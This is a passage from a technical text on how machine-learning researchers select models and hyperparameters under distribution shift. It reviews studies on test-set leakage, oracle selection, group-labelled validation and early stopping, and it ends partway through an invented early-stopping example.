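Some papers report a hyperparameter value without explaining how it was chosen. In *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021) tested Learning from Failure, a method that trains a deliberately biased network and gives more weight to the examples it gets wrong. The method's original paper sets the strength of the bias at 0.7 and does not describe model selection. When Shrestha and colleagues used that value to classify hair colour in photos of celebrities, the model was right for 86% of blond men, the rarest group, but did badly on everyone else. A value of 0.1 worked best overall.

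Checking code now takes less effort. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an audit in which authors declare which results their code should reproduce. An AI agent then compares the code with the paper, runs it where feasible and lists what it could not verify. A human reviewer approves any request to the authors. Such an audit could catch code that implements a different selection rule from the one in the paper. It would probably miss a learning rate picked using target-domain data, because the code reproduces the reported accuracy however the learning rate was chosen.

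### VQA-CP and its useless baselines

VQA-CP is a benchmark for visual question answering, in which a model receives a picture and a question and picks one of more than a thousand answers. In the older dataset VQA v2, the answer to most questions of the form "Is there a ... in the image?" is yes, so a model can often guess the answer without using the picture. To penalize such guessing, the makers of VQA-CP sorted the questions of VQA v2 into 65 types by their first few words, grouped the examples that shared a type and an answer, and assigned these groups at random to the training or test set. An answer that is common for a question type in training is therefore usually rare for that type in the test set.

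Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, reviewed eleven methods for this benchmark, three of them by members of their own team. Their table marks each method for three faults:

- Most methods relied on knowing how the split was built. One even used the question-type annotations from which the makers had created it.
- Almost all used the test set to select models, since VQA-CP has no official validation set.
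- Almost all measured accuracy on familiar data only after retraining the model on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced.

To show how much these practices could inflate a score, Teney, Kafle and colleagues built baselines with no practical use. One ignores the image and draws answers at random, inverting the frequency of each answer for each question type in the training data so that rare answers become common. Another uses an ordinary trained model but gives its second-ranked answer instead of its top one. For a yes/no question, this is usually the opposite answer.

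A third baseline resembles published methods more closely. It adds copies of the training questions paired with the wrong pictures and penalizes the model, with weight $\lambda$, for giving the right answer to them. In the table, accuracies are in percent, and "familiar data" means 8,000 examples held out from the VQA-CP training set.

| Model | Familiar data, all questions | Test, all questions | Test, yes/no | Test, number | Test, other |
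|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 37.6 | 10.4 | 25.9 | 9.3 | 2.6 |
| Random answers, inverted | 24.4 | 31.8 | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary trained model | 64.7 | 38.8 | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 |
| The same, top answer discarded | 30.9 | 40.6 | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 |
| Wrong-picture penalty, $\lambda=5$ | 59.3 | 51.2 | 75.1 | 24.3 | 46.0 |
| Wrong-picture penalty, $\lambda=12$ | 54.2 | 55.4 | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 |
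| Learned-Mixin+H (published method) | not reported | 52.0 | 72.6 | 31.1 | 47.0 |

Inverted random answers beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. On overall score, the penalty with $\lambda=12$ beat the best of these methods, Learned-Mixin+H, by 3.4 points.

A researcher who chooses $\lambda$ by overall test accuracy will prefer 12 to 5 and gain 4.2 points. But the larger value is 1.8 points worse on the "other" questions, which are the hardest to guess, and 5.0 points worse on familiar data. This can happen even if the researcher doesn't know that the answers are inverted, because any setting that exploits the inversion raises the test score. Early stopping based on test accuracy can have the same effect. Random answers can beat a trained model on some questions, so the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy may be one that has hardly learned anything.

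Retraining on VQA v2 hides most of the penalty's harm to performance on familiar data. With $\lambda=12$, the penalized model scores 10.5 points below the ordinary model on that data, but only 2.7 points below it after retraining.

The penalty may still help. When Teney, Kafle and colleagues trained and tested only on "other" questions, $\lambda=4$ raised test accuracy from 46.0% to 48.0% and lowered accuracy on familiar data from 59.1% to 56.9%. Every positive value they tried lowered accuracy on familiar data, so choosing $\lambda$ by training-domain validation would have led to $\lambda=0$, and finding the 2-point gain required test labels. They also reported the epoch with the best test accuracy, a practice they criticize, so part of the gain may be due to that choice.

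The audit shows that a model could score high on VQA-CP without being able to answer questions about pictures. It does not measure how much of each published method's score came from using the test set, because Teney, Kafle and colleagues did not retune those methods. The scores by question type give some indication, though. RUBi, one of the eleven methods, scores 25.7 points above the audit's ordinary model on yes/no questions and 0.8 points below it on "other" questions. The small deficit means little because the implementations differ. But such a large gain on the questions that are easiest to game is hard to take as evidence of better reasoning.

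### What adaptation papers said and what their code did

VQA-CP could be an unusual case, since its split was so easy to exploit. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021) surveyed 49 papers on unsupervised domain adaptation that leading conferences had accepted between 2015 and 2021. By definition, developers in this field have no target labels. Of the 49 papers, 35 had an official code repository, so the survey could compare the stated selection method with the one in the code.

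| Selection method | Papers that name it | Repositories that use it |
|---|---|---|
| All target labels | 0 | 30 |
| Some target labels | 3 | 2 |
| Target labels with a consistency score | 0 | 1 |
| Accuracy on the training domain, alone or with the loss | 2 | 1 |
| A score that needs no labels from the target | 6 | 1 |
| None named | 24 | – |

The code in 33 of the 35 repositories used target labels for selection, but only three papers reported this. The paper and the code agreed in just two cases. Six papers named a method designed to work without target labels, but the code for five of them used the labels.

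Released code is not always the code that produced a paper's tables, so some of these authors may have selected their models differently from what their scripts suggest. The 14 papers without code could be better or worse. Even so, 33 of 35 leaves little doubt about the field's normal practice at the time. This result doesn't apply directly to domain generalization, where many researchers have adopted DomainBed's rules.

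Specialists knew about the practice. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) listed nine works that tuned on some or all of the target labels. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) still found that most papers selected checkpoints with the oracle. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) describes a "mini 'replication crisis'" and finds the same lack of a sound validation procedure in two related settings, adapting a model without the original training data and adapting a model that is already in use.

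Older and simpler methods have the same problem. *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou et al., 2024) checked how the original papers had validated the methods it benchmarks, most of which adapt a conventional classifier instead of training a deep network. Some papers didn't discuss validation, and others fixed the hyperparameters without tuning them. Of those that used cross-validation, some ran it on the training domain and others on the target domain.

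### Running the adaptation methods again

Musgrave and colleagues also tested whether the reported progress would still appear in a fair comparison. For each year, they chose the task where the best new methods had the largest average lead over DANN, an early adaptation method often used as a baseline. On Office-Home, that lead grew from 4.0 points in 2017 to 20.3 in 2021.

They then ran methods from 20 papers, along with several simple baselines, on 19 pairs of domains. For each pair, they tried 100 random hyperparameter settings per method with each of two choices of network layer to adapt. At first they kept the oracle for every method. The largest lead over DANN fell to 7.9 points on Office-Home, and from the reported 15.7 points to 5.6 on Office31, a smaller dataset with three domains. Averaged over all pairs in a dataset, the best method beat DANN by 4.1 points on Office-Home and 2.0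 on Office31.

The likely explanation for this drop is that earlier papers tuned DANN too little. Musgrave and colleagues note that papers seldom reimplement their baselines, so a weak early result can be copied for years. Hidden use of target labels can't explain the drop, because every method in the new comparison still had access to those labels, but other changes may have contributed. Musgrave and colleagues trained on 20% fewer pictures, measured accuracy on target pictures that the methods had not trained on, and gave each class equal weight.

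They then ran a similar search on 11 of the pairs without the oracle, choosing models by scores computed from unlabelled target data. Before choosing, they discarded any model that did clearly worse on the training domain than one without adaptation. The table shows how many points lower target accuracy was than with the oracle, for five of the 15 methods and two of the scores, information maximization and deep embedded validation (DEV).

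| Method | Loss with information maximization | Loss with DEV |
|---|---|---|
| BSP | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| RTN | 2.6 | 11.0 |
| MCC | 6.4 | 3.3 |
| DANN | 9.3 | 5.5 |
| GVB | 9.9 | 16.0 |
| Average of all 15 methods | 7.0 | 9.0 |

The average loss exceeded the best method's average lead over DANN in the oracle comparison. Choosing both the method and its settings without target labels could be worse than not adapting at all. For adaptation from product pictures to art, information maximization picked a model with 50.2% accuracy from a pool whose best model reached 66.5%. A model without adaptation scored 59.5%, though on a different part of the art pictures.

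The losses reflect both the weakness of the scores available in 2021 and the advantage of the oracle, so a better score would shrink them. They also vary widely between pairs of domains. For most methods, the standard deviation of the loss is about as large as the loss or larger, so the order of the methods in the table is not reliable.

### Equal access and unequal benefit

Researchers have defended selection on the target in two ways. The first defence is that there is no proper alternative, because a validation set taken from the training data doesn't reflect the shift. Teney, Kafle and colleagues report that some authors used the VQA-CP test set for this reason while admitting that it was a problem. But these benchmarks are meant to simulate the lack of a good validation set. Three of the eleven VQA-CP methods held out part of the training data, and their authors found it good enough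 for early stopping or for tuning hyperparameters. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* mentions the second defence, that results tuned on target labels are an upper bound on how well a method could do. That is reasonable if the paper says so, but it is misleading to list the number in a table as the method's accuracy.

The other defence, that the ranking is still fair because every method gets the same advantage, often fails because authors copy baseline results from earlier papers. Even the table that Yu and colleagues give for the standard protocol combines results from two method papers with results from DomainBed.

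The defence also fails when the access really is equal. Suppose the candidates of method $m$ have target accuracies that roughly follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_m$ and standard deviation $\sigma_m$. The selection score has correlation $\rho_m$ with target accuracy, and $a_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.87 for $K=20$. If score and accuracy are jointly normal, the chosen candidate's expected accuracy is

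$$\mu_m+\rho_m\,a_K\,\sigma_m.$$

An oracle without measurement error has $\rho_m=1$ for every method, so each method's gain from the oracle is proportional to $\sigma_m$, the spread of its candidates. If two methods both average 60%, with standard deviations of 1 and 3 points, and each gets 20 trials, the oracle picks models at about 61.9% and 65.6%, a lead of 3.7 points for the second method. The lead falls to 1.1 points with a score whose correlation is 0.3, and to zero with an uninformative score. The second method does produce some better models, but a developer without target labels would mostly fail to find them.

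Having more hyperparameters, or ones with a strong effect such as IRM's penalty weight, tends to widen the spread. Lalou and colleagues compared 20 adaptation methods under selection with and without target labels. Three of them, KMM, EntOT and ClassRegOT, lost up to 10% accuracy without the labels, possibly because they have more hyperparameters or are more sensitive to them. Simple linear methods ranked best without labels. The true losses are probably a little larger, because Lalou and colleagues gave each method the label-free score that had worked best for it on the target domains.

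Shrestha and colleagues varied the validation data directly. For each method, they trained nine models on the celebrity photos, with three learning rates and three strengths of regularization. They then selected a model by a weighted accuracy over four groups, each a combination of hair colour and gender:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\alpha)=\frac{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}\,\mathrm{Acc}_g}{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}}.$$

Here $p_g$ is the share of group $g$ in the data. With $\alpha=1$ the weights match the training data, with $\alpha=0$ all groups count equally, and negative values favour the rare groups. Shrestha and colleagues tried seven values of $\alpha$ from −1 to 2 and measured how much the selected model's test accuracy changed.

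Accuracy on blond men changed most with $\alpha$ for group upweighting, GroupDRO and RUBi. These three methods had also beaten standard training by 7 to 8 points in the main comparison, where Shrestha and colleagues selected models with equal weight on every group. IRM and a method called Learning Not to Learn hardly depended on $\alpha$, but neither improved on standard training. Much of the three successful methods' gain may therefore depend on having validation data that resembles the test data. All the methods chose from equally large pools in this experiment, so unequal search effort can't be the cause.

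Oracle selection doesn't always favour the specialised method, as DomainBed's averages suggested. *NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) measured how many points each of 16 methods gained when models were selected using target data instead of training-domain data.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| EoA (an ensemble of averaged models) | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| SWAD (averages checkpoints) | 1.61 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
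| CORAL | 1.18 | 3.18 | 0.19 |
| ERM | 2.66 | 3.59 | 0.39 |
| GroupDRO | 2.09 | 4.93 | 0.16 |
| IRM | 4.14 | 5.77 | 0.00 |

On PACS, ERM gained more from oracle selection, which uses target-domain data, than 12 of the 15 specialised methods did. On VLCS, it gained more than 9 of them. Using the oracle instead of training-domain validation for both ERM and EoA would shift their comparison on VLCS by 3.4 points in ERM's favour. EoA benefits little from the oracle because it averages away most of the variation between models.

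On VLCS, ERM gained 3.59 points, far more than the 0.1 to 0.4 points it gained with DomainBed's oracle, which had more limited access to target data. The two studies differ in other ways, but unlimited access to the target probably explains some of the difference. On NICO++, most methods gained less than half a point. Zhang, He and colleagues attribute this to a more consistent relation between images and labels across the dataset's domains, and they recommend NICO++ partly because undisclosed tuning improves results on it so little.

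### Fixing one configuration

Some authors now limit tuning by choosing one set of hyperparameters and using it everywhere. In *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026) propose a method that pulls image features towards fixed text descriptions of the classes. They tried four values for each of the two weights on its additional loss terms, chose the pair with the best validation accuracy for a ResNet-50 on PACS, and kept it for six datasets and many other networks. They cite Yu and colleagues' warning about evaluation bias as a reason.

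This rules out separate weights for each target domain or dataset, and readers can easily check it. Lyou and colleagues also plot the results of all 16 pairs on four datasets, which shows how much the results could have improved with further tuning. They concede that different weights would have done slightly better on some datasets, such as VLCS and Terra Incognita.

With both of this method's weights set to zero, a ResNet-50 averages 35.5% on DomainNet. With weights chosen on PACS, it averages 58.3%. If the weights came from PACS as described, tuning on DomainNet can't explain the gain, which makes it more convincing than the same gain from tuning on each dataset.

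The learning rate still varied with the type of network, and on Office-Home the image network stayed frozen for the first 1,000 updates to stabilize training. The paper's "single universal hyperparameter setting" therefore covers the loss weights but not the whole training procedure. A fixed configuration also doesn't show whether earlier target results shaped the method itself. The baselines were less constrained in one respect, because their hyperparameters could differ for each target domain.

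PACS needs separate treatment because it supplied the validation data. Each of its four styles is the target in one rotation and a training domain in the other three. If the weights were chosen by validation accuracy averaged over all four rotations, labelled sketches influenced the choice, and the same weights then produced the result for sketches as an unseen domain. The effect is probably small, since there were only 16 pairs to choose from. Choosing the weights on one dataset and leaving that dataset out of the reported average would avoid it.

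## Validation data with group labels

Researchers who study shortcuts often choose models using validation examples labeled with both the class and the attribute behind the shortcut, such as a picture's background. With these labels, they can tell which candidate models rely on the shortcut without using any target data. However, most developers don't have such labels.

### Groups and worst-group accuracy

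A group is a combination of class and attribute. In Waterbirds, the classes are waterbird and landbird and the attribute is the background, which gives four groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or land. In the training set, about 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background. In the validation and test sets, only half do. *Mind the GAP* (2024), which proposes a training method for such data, lists the counts:

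| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

The worst-group accuracy of candidate $c$ is $\min_g A_g(c)$, where $A_g(c)$ is its accuracy on group $g$. Suppose the target domain contains the same groups in unknown proportions $q_g$, and the distribution within each group is unchanged. The candidate's target accuracy is then $\sum_g q_g A_g(c)$, which is at least its worst-group accuracy for any proportions. This guarantee does not hold if the target contains new groups, such as birds on snow.

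The average accuracy of a candidate $c$ is $\sum_g p_g A_g(c)$, where $p_g$ is group $g$'s share of the validation data and $A_g(c)$ is the candidate's accuracy on that group, so a small group hardly affects the average. Shrestha and colleagues used CelebA, a set of celebrity photos grouped by hair colour and gender, in which only 182 of the 19,867 validation photos show blond men. If a candidate's accuracy on blond men falls by 40 points, its average falls by 0.37 points, and a gain of 0.4 points on the other photos more than offsets that.

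Selecting models by average accuracy can hide the whole benefit of a specialized method. Sagawa and colleagues trained models on CelebA with ERM and with GroupDRO, applied here to groups instead of domains. With ordinary regularization, both methods had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1%. With much stronger regularization, GroupDRO reached 86.7% and ERM fell to 37.8%. But GroupDRO's average accuracy fell from 94.7% to 93.5% with the stronger regularization. A developer who compared only those averages would choose ordinary regularization, which gains 1.2 points of average accuracy but loses 45.6 points on the worst group, and would conclude that GroupDRO does no better than ERM.

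Group labels would also have revealed the flaw in the lighting classifier from the camera example, which scored 95% in validation. It misclassifies every daylight picture of the night-active species, so its worst-group accuracy is zero, compared with 85% for the classifier that uses the animal's shape. But the team would need to suspect that lighting was a problem and to have some daylight pictures of that species.

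Waterbirds makes model selection unusually easy because its validation set balances the backgrounds within each class. Sagawa and colleagues stress that developers normally split their validation data off from the training data at random, which would keep the small groups small. At the training proportions, the 1,199 validation pictures would include about 14 waterbirds on land instead of 133, and each error on one of them would lower accuracy on that group by 7 points. The balanced backgrounds also help a developer who ignores the group labels. A classifier that looks only at the background is right on 95% of the training pictures but only 50% of the validation pictures, so the developer could detect the problem from average accuracy alone.

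### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a method, JTT, that raises worst-group accuracy without group labels on the training data. It has four steps:

1. Train a first model with ERM for $T$ epochs.
2. Collect the training examples that this model gets wrong.
3. Build a new training set that contains each of these examples $\lambda$ times and every other example once.
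4. Train a second model on the new set with ERM.

The method relies on the first model learning the shortcut, so that many of its errors are examples where the shortcut fails. On Waterbirds, the errors included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. That group made up 19.1% of the errors but only 1.2% of the training set. These figures imply about 257 errors. With the chosen $\lambda$ of 100, copies of those pictures would make up about 85% of the new training set, so the result depends heavily on $T$ and $\lambda$.

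Liu and colleagues chose both values, the learning rate, the regularization and the stopping point by worst-group validation accuracy, and computing this requires group labels. They then repeated the selection using average validation accuracy for JTT and two other methods that train without group labels, Learning from Failure and CVaR DRO. CVaR DRO minimizes the loss on the hardest fraction of the training examples. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

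| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | Waterbirds, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9 | 62.0 | 64.4 | 36.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 44.1 | 77.2 | 24.4 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 62.5 | 81.1 | 40.6 |

ERM scored 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA, but Liu and colleagues had tuned it with group labels too. JTT tuned without the labels is more fairly compared with the ERM models that Sagawa and colleagues trained with default regularization, which scored 60.0% and 41.1%. The two studies differ in details such as batch size, but these results give no evidence that JTT beats standard training without group labels.

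JTT therefore does without group labels only in training. Liu and colleagues write that it still needs them in validation to do well. A later paper that lists JTT simply as a method "without group labels" omits the validation labels, which raised its accuracy by 24 points on one dataset and 40 on the other.

JTT needs very few of these labels. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set (119 pictures), it still reached 86.9%, though with a twentieth it fell to 76.0%. On CelebA, a twentieth was enough, but that was 993 pictures. For many developers, the harder part is knowing which attribute to label. In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024), Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues built a dataset with two independent shortcuts and gave the methods labels for only one. Methods that used those labels less were better at avoiding both shortcuts.

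### The same search without the labels

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared seven methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" often signal a contradiction. The task in CivilComments is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and the dataset's attributes record mentions of demographic groups such as Muslims or women.

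Four of the methods balance the data. Reweighting draws examples so that every class, or every group, appears equally often in training. Subsampling discards examples until every class, or every group, is the same size as the smallest. For each method and dataset, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues drew 50 random hyperparameter combinations and trained each five times. They chose the combination and the epoch by worst-group validation accuracy, then measured how much worst-group test accuracy fell if they chose by average validation accuracy instead. The last column below subtracts that fall from the worst-group test accuracy obtained with the first criterion.

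| Method | Group labels in training | Chosen with group labels | Fall without them | Chosen without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 73.5 | 15.6 | 57.9 |
| JTT | no | 74.1 | 19.7 | 54.4 |
| Class reweighting | no | 76.2 | 13.1 | 63.1 |
| Class subsampling | no | 69.6 | 24.4 | 45.2 |
| Group reweighting | yes | 78.4 | 17.2 | 61.2 |
| Group subsampling | yes | 78.8 | 10.4 | 68.4 |
| GroupDRO | yes | 80.5 | 14.9 | 65.6 |

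Without group labels for validation, JTT goes from 0.6 points ahead of ERM to 3.5 points behind. Class reweighting, which has no more hyperparameters to tune than ERM, increases its lead from 2.7 points to 5.2. ERM loses 15.6 points, a larger drop than three of the specialised methods have, so a fair comparison must again use the same selection rule for ERM and the new method.

In the last three rows, models are selected without group labels even though the training data has them. This is unlikely in practice, because a developer could set aside some of the labeled training examples for validation. The rows do show how much each method depends on good model selection. Group subsampling depends on it least, probably because its candidate models differ less. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularization and no early stopping, group subsampling lost 1.5 points, while the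 other methods lost between 6.5 and 12.

The reversal for JTT is less certain than the general fall. The figures are averages over four datasets, and the falls have no error bars. JTT's score on CelebA had a standard deviation of 7.7 points between runs, enough to move the four-dataset average by about 2 points. The experiment also tests only average accuracy as a replacement for worst-group accuracy, and average accuracy is the replacement most likely to miss poor performance on a small group.

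A larger search reversed the ranking of ERM and JTT on CelebA, even with group labels. Liu and colleagues reported 47.2% for ERM and 81.1% for JTT, whereas Youbi Idrissi and colleagues reported 79.7% for ERM and 75.6% for JTT. The first study tried three pairs of learning rate and regularization for ERM, and the second tried 50 combinations that also varied the batch size. Most of JTT's published gain on this dataset therefore probably came from comparing it with an ERM baseline that had not been thoroughly tuned.

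### Worst-class accuracy

The simplest substitute is worst-class accuracy, a candidate's accuracy on the class where it does worst, which needs only the class labels that every validation set already has. It helps when the neglected group belongs to a rare class, because the group then makes up a larger share of that class than of the whole validation set. Blond men are 0.9% of all CelebA validation pictures but 6% of the blond ones. A 40-point fall in accuracy on them therefore lowers accuracy on the blond class by 2.4 points, compared with 0.37 points for average accuracy.

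Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this rule in *Change is Hard*, a benchmark of 20 algorithms and 12 datasets. For each trained model, they compared the checkpoint a rule picked with the one that had the best worst-group accuracy on the test set. Selecting by worst-class accuracy lost 2.4 points of worst-group accuracy on average, compared with 3.4 for balanced accuracy (the mean of the per-class accuracies) and 10.2 for overall accuracy. The table gives the losses for seven of the datasets, ordered by how rare the rarest class is, according to the paper's class statistics.

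| Dataset | Share of the rarest class | Loss with overall accuracy | Loss with worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXRMultisite (chest X-rays) | 1.5% | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | about 10% | 19.9 | 0.1 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 10% | 30.9 | 0.4 |
| CelebA | 15% | 18.6 | 5.0 |
| Waterbirds | 23% | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| MultiNLI | 33% | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | about 44% | 1.9 | 1.5 |

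The rule helps most on datasets with one fairly rare class and little where the classes are nearly equal in size. The exception is CXRMultisite, which has the most unequal classes but where the rule recovers only 1.3 points.

These losses come from choosing when to stop a training run. To choose hyperparameters, Yang and colleagues ran a search of 16 trials per algorithm, and lost less than 2 points on average when they validated with worst-class instead of worst-group accuracy. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues lost far more, 10 to 24 points, by using average accuracy.

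Worst-class accuracy can still be high when a model relies on a shortcut that works equally well for every class. If the Waterbirds validation set had the same proportions as the training set, a classifier that used only the background would score about 95% on both waterbirds and landbirds, so its worst-class accuracy would be about 95% even though its worst-group accuracy would be zero. Selecting models by worst-class accuracy therefore loses little on Waterbirds largely because the backgrounds in the validation set are balanced.

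JTT does no better under this rule. The scores that Yang and colleagues report average 64.1% for ERM and 58.9% for JTT on the four datasets that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues used, and 59.9% and 60.1% over all twelve datasets. CRT, which trains the network normally and then retrains its last layer with the classes balanced, averages 66.1% over the twelve, but more than two fifths of its lead over ERM comes from CheXpert. Yang and colleagues found consistent gains over ERM only on datasets where the main problem was a spurious correlation or a rare class. The methods did not improve on ERM where the test set contained attributes missing from training.

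### Groups inferred from a biased model

A developer can also try to infer the groups. In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) train a second model that is meant to rely on the shortcut and use its predictions in place of the attribute labels. They first train a network on the pictures without labels, then freeze it and train a single linear layer on top to predict the class. Such a limited model tends to learn the easiest pattern, so its mistakes should mark examples where the shortcut fails.

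Let $S_{y,b}$ be the validation examples of class $y$ for which the biased model predicts class $b$. With $K$ classes, the score of candidate $c$ is

$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y=1}^{K}\sum_{b=1}^{K}\ \frac{1}{|S_{y,b}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S_{y,b}}\mathbf{1}[f_c(x)=y].$$

This is the average accuracy over the inferred groups. When there are few classes, Tsirigotis and colleagues recommend using the lowest group accuracy instead, as they did on Waterbirds and CelebA.

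The camera team could use this method without suspecting that lighting was the problem. Suppose it has 1,000 validation pictures of each species, 950 of them in that species' usual lighting, and its biased model relies only on lighting. The inferred groups then have 950, 50, 50 and 950 pictures. A candidate that relies on lighting gets 100% in the two large groups and 0% in the two small ones, for an average of 50%. The shape classifier scores about 85% and is selected. Unlike leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, the inferred groups reveal this shortcut, as long as the old cameras took a few pictures of species outside their usual lighting.

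If the biased model instead predicts every validation picture correctly, the two small groups are empty and the score is just ordinary accuracy, on which the lighting classifier scores higher, 95% to 85%. Tsirigotis and colleagues warn that this can happen when the biased model has fitted its training set completely. They compared their limited model with one trained end to end on the class labels, using a version of the image dataset CIFAR-10 in which the type of corruption nearly always matches the class. Across a hyperparameter search, the score's correlation with group-balanced test accuracy was 0.82 with the limited model (95% interval 0.72 to 0.89) and 0.69 with the end-to-end model (0.59 to 0.77).

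Tsirigotis and colleagues combined the rule with a training method that also uses the biased model, which they call uLA. The table shows the worst-group accuracy they report for uLA and three other methods. LC is a similar training method that needs group labels in the validation data, and MaskTune hides the parts of a picture that a first model relied on, then trains again.

| Method | Group labels in validation | Waterbirds | CelebA |
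|---|---|---|---|
| LC | yes | 90.5 | 88.1 |
| JTT | yes | 86.0 | 81.1 |
| MaskTune | no | 86.4 | 78.0 |
| uLA | no | 86.1 | 86.5 |

On both datasets, uLA did at least as well as JTT did with group labels. But the training method and the selection rule are both new, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the rule. The comparison with ERM is also unreliable. Tsirigotis and colleagues list an ERM baseline of 72.6% and 47.2% as chosen without group labels, but these figures come from Liu and colleagues, who used group labels to tune ERM.

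Neither inferred groups nor true group labels can help when the validation set has no examples that contradict the shortcut. Tsirigotis and colleagues built such a case from photos of a robot arm holding coloured objects, with some combinations of shape and colour appearing only in the test set. With three colours per shape in training, ERM scored 47.7% and GroupDRO, which had the group labels, scored 46.0%. Their method scored 80.5%, mainly because of its pretraining.

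Mislabelled examples cause a different problem. If someone labels a landbird on land as a waterbird, a biased model that calls it a landbird seems to have made a mistake, and the picture is grouped with the waterbirds on land. The best candidate models also call it a landbird, so their correct predictions count as errors. If ten of the 50 pictures in a group were mislabelled this way, a perfect classifier would score only 80% on that group.

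Ghaznavi and colleagues found that even rough groups can be useful. They divide the validation data into two parts so that the relation between an ERM model's predictions and the labels differs as much as possible between them. They then split each part by class and choose the candidate with the highest accuracy on its worst group. On datasets with spurious correlations, the minority group's share of a class differed by 28.7 percentage points on average between the two parts. If a candidate does 40 points worse on the minority, its accuracies on the two parts will therefore differ by about 11 points. That gap is smaller than the one with true group labels, but much larger than the 0.37 points in CelebA's average. For MultiNLI and CivilComments, however, they chose their models with true group labels.

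### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not agreed on a replacement for group labels, and many still use them. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) chooses every method's checkpoint by worst-group validation accuracy, including methods designed to work without group labels, so that all have the same advantage. As with the oracle, the methods may not benefit equally, since some perform far worse without the labels while others lose less.

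Other recent papers use the substitutes. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) tried average, worst-class and worst-group accuracy and settled on worst-class accuracy for comparisons without group labels. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tunes its group-based baselines on true groups where they are available and on estimated groups elsewhere. *GRIT* (2025) chooses models in two ways and reports both results, which shows how much of a gain depends on the labels. One rule maximizes the lowest accuracy over eight groups, and the other weights the groups by their frequency in training. The second rule gives each of the two rarest groups a weight of 0.125%, so a 40-point fall in accuracy on one of them lowers the score by 0.05 points.

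The smallest reported drop in worst-group accuracy from going without group labels is in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026). Its method, POTER, reached 90.9% on Waterbirds with group labels in the validation set and 89.3% without them, using average validation accuracy as the selection rule. According to the paper, the validation data must resemble the test data. They do on Waterbirds, where both have balanced backgrounds, but a developer with skewed validation data could lose more than 1.6 points.

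Validation with true group labels can also be misleading if the smallest group has too few examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a validation set with just two minority examples, where a long search may pick a model that got both right by luck. A model that is right half the time on the minority has a 25% chance of getting both right, so about five of 20 such models will. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) compared tuning on the worst group's loss with tuning on the overall loss, using 260 training points in one experiment and 26,000 in another. When the goal was to do well on the worst group, tuning on that group's loss was better with plenty of data, but with little data that loss was so noisy that tuning on the overall loss was often more reliable.

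## Choosing when to stop training

A model changes with every training update, so the developer also has to choose which version to keep. In early stopping, the developer scores the model on validation data at regular intervals, ends the run once the score has stopped improving, and keeps the checkpoint with the best score. The patience is the number of consecutive checks without improvement that the developer allows before ending the run.

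Early stopping saves computation and limits overfitting to the training examples. Under a domain shift, it has the same weaknesses as any selection method that uses training-domain data. Unlike a rule that ranks finished candidates, it can also end the run before the best candidate exists.

### Two curves with different peaks

The table gives invented accuracies, in percent, for one training run of the camera team's classifier. The team checks the model every 500 updates, and the last two columns show the accuracy it would have at two possible new sites.

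| Updates | Validation accuracy | Target accuracy at site A | Target accuracy at site B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80 | 41 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 88 | 47 | 66 |
| 1,500 | 92 | 52 | 63 |
| 2,000 | 92 | 58 | 58 |
| 2,500 | 91 | 63 | 55 |
| 3,000 | 92 | 67 | 53 |
| 3,500 | 92 | 69 | 52 |

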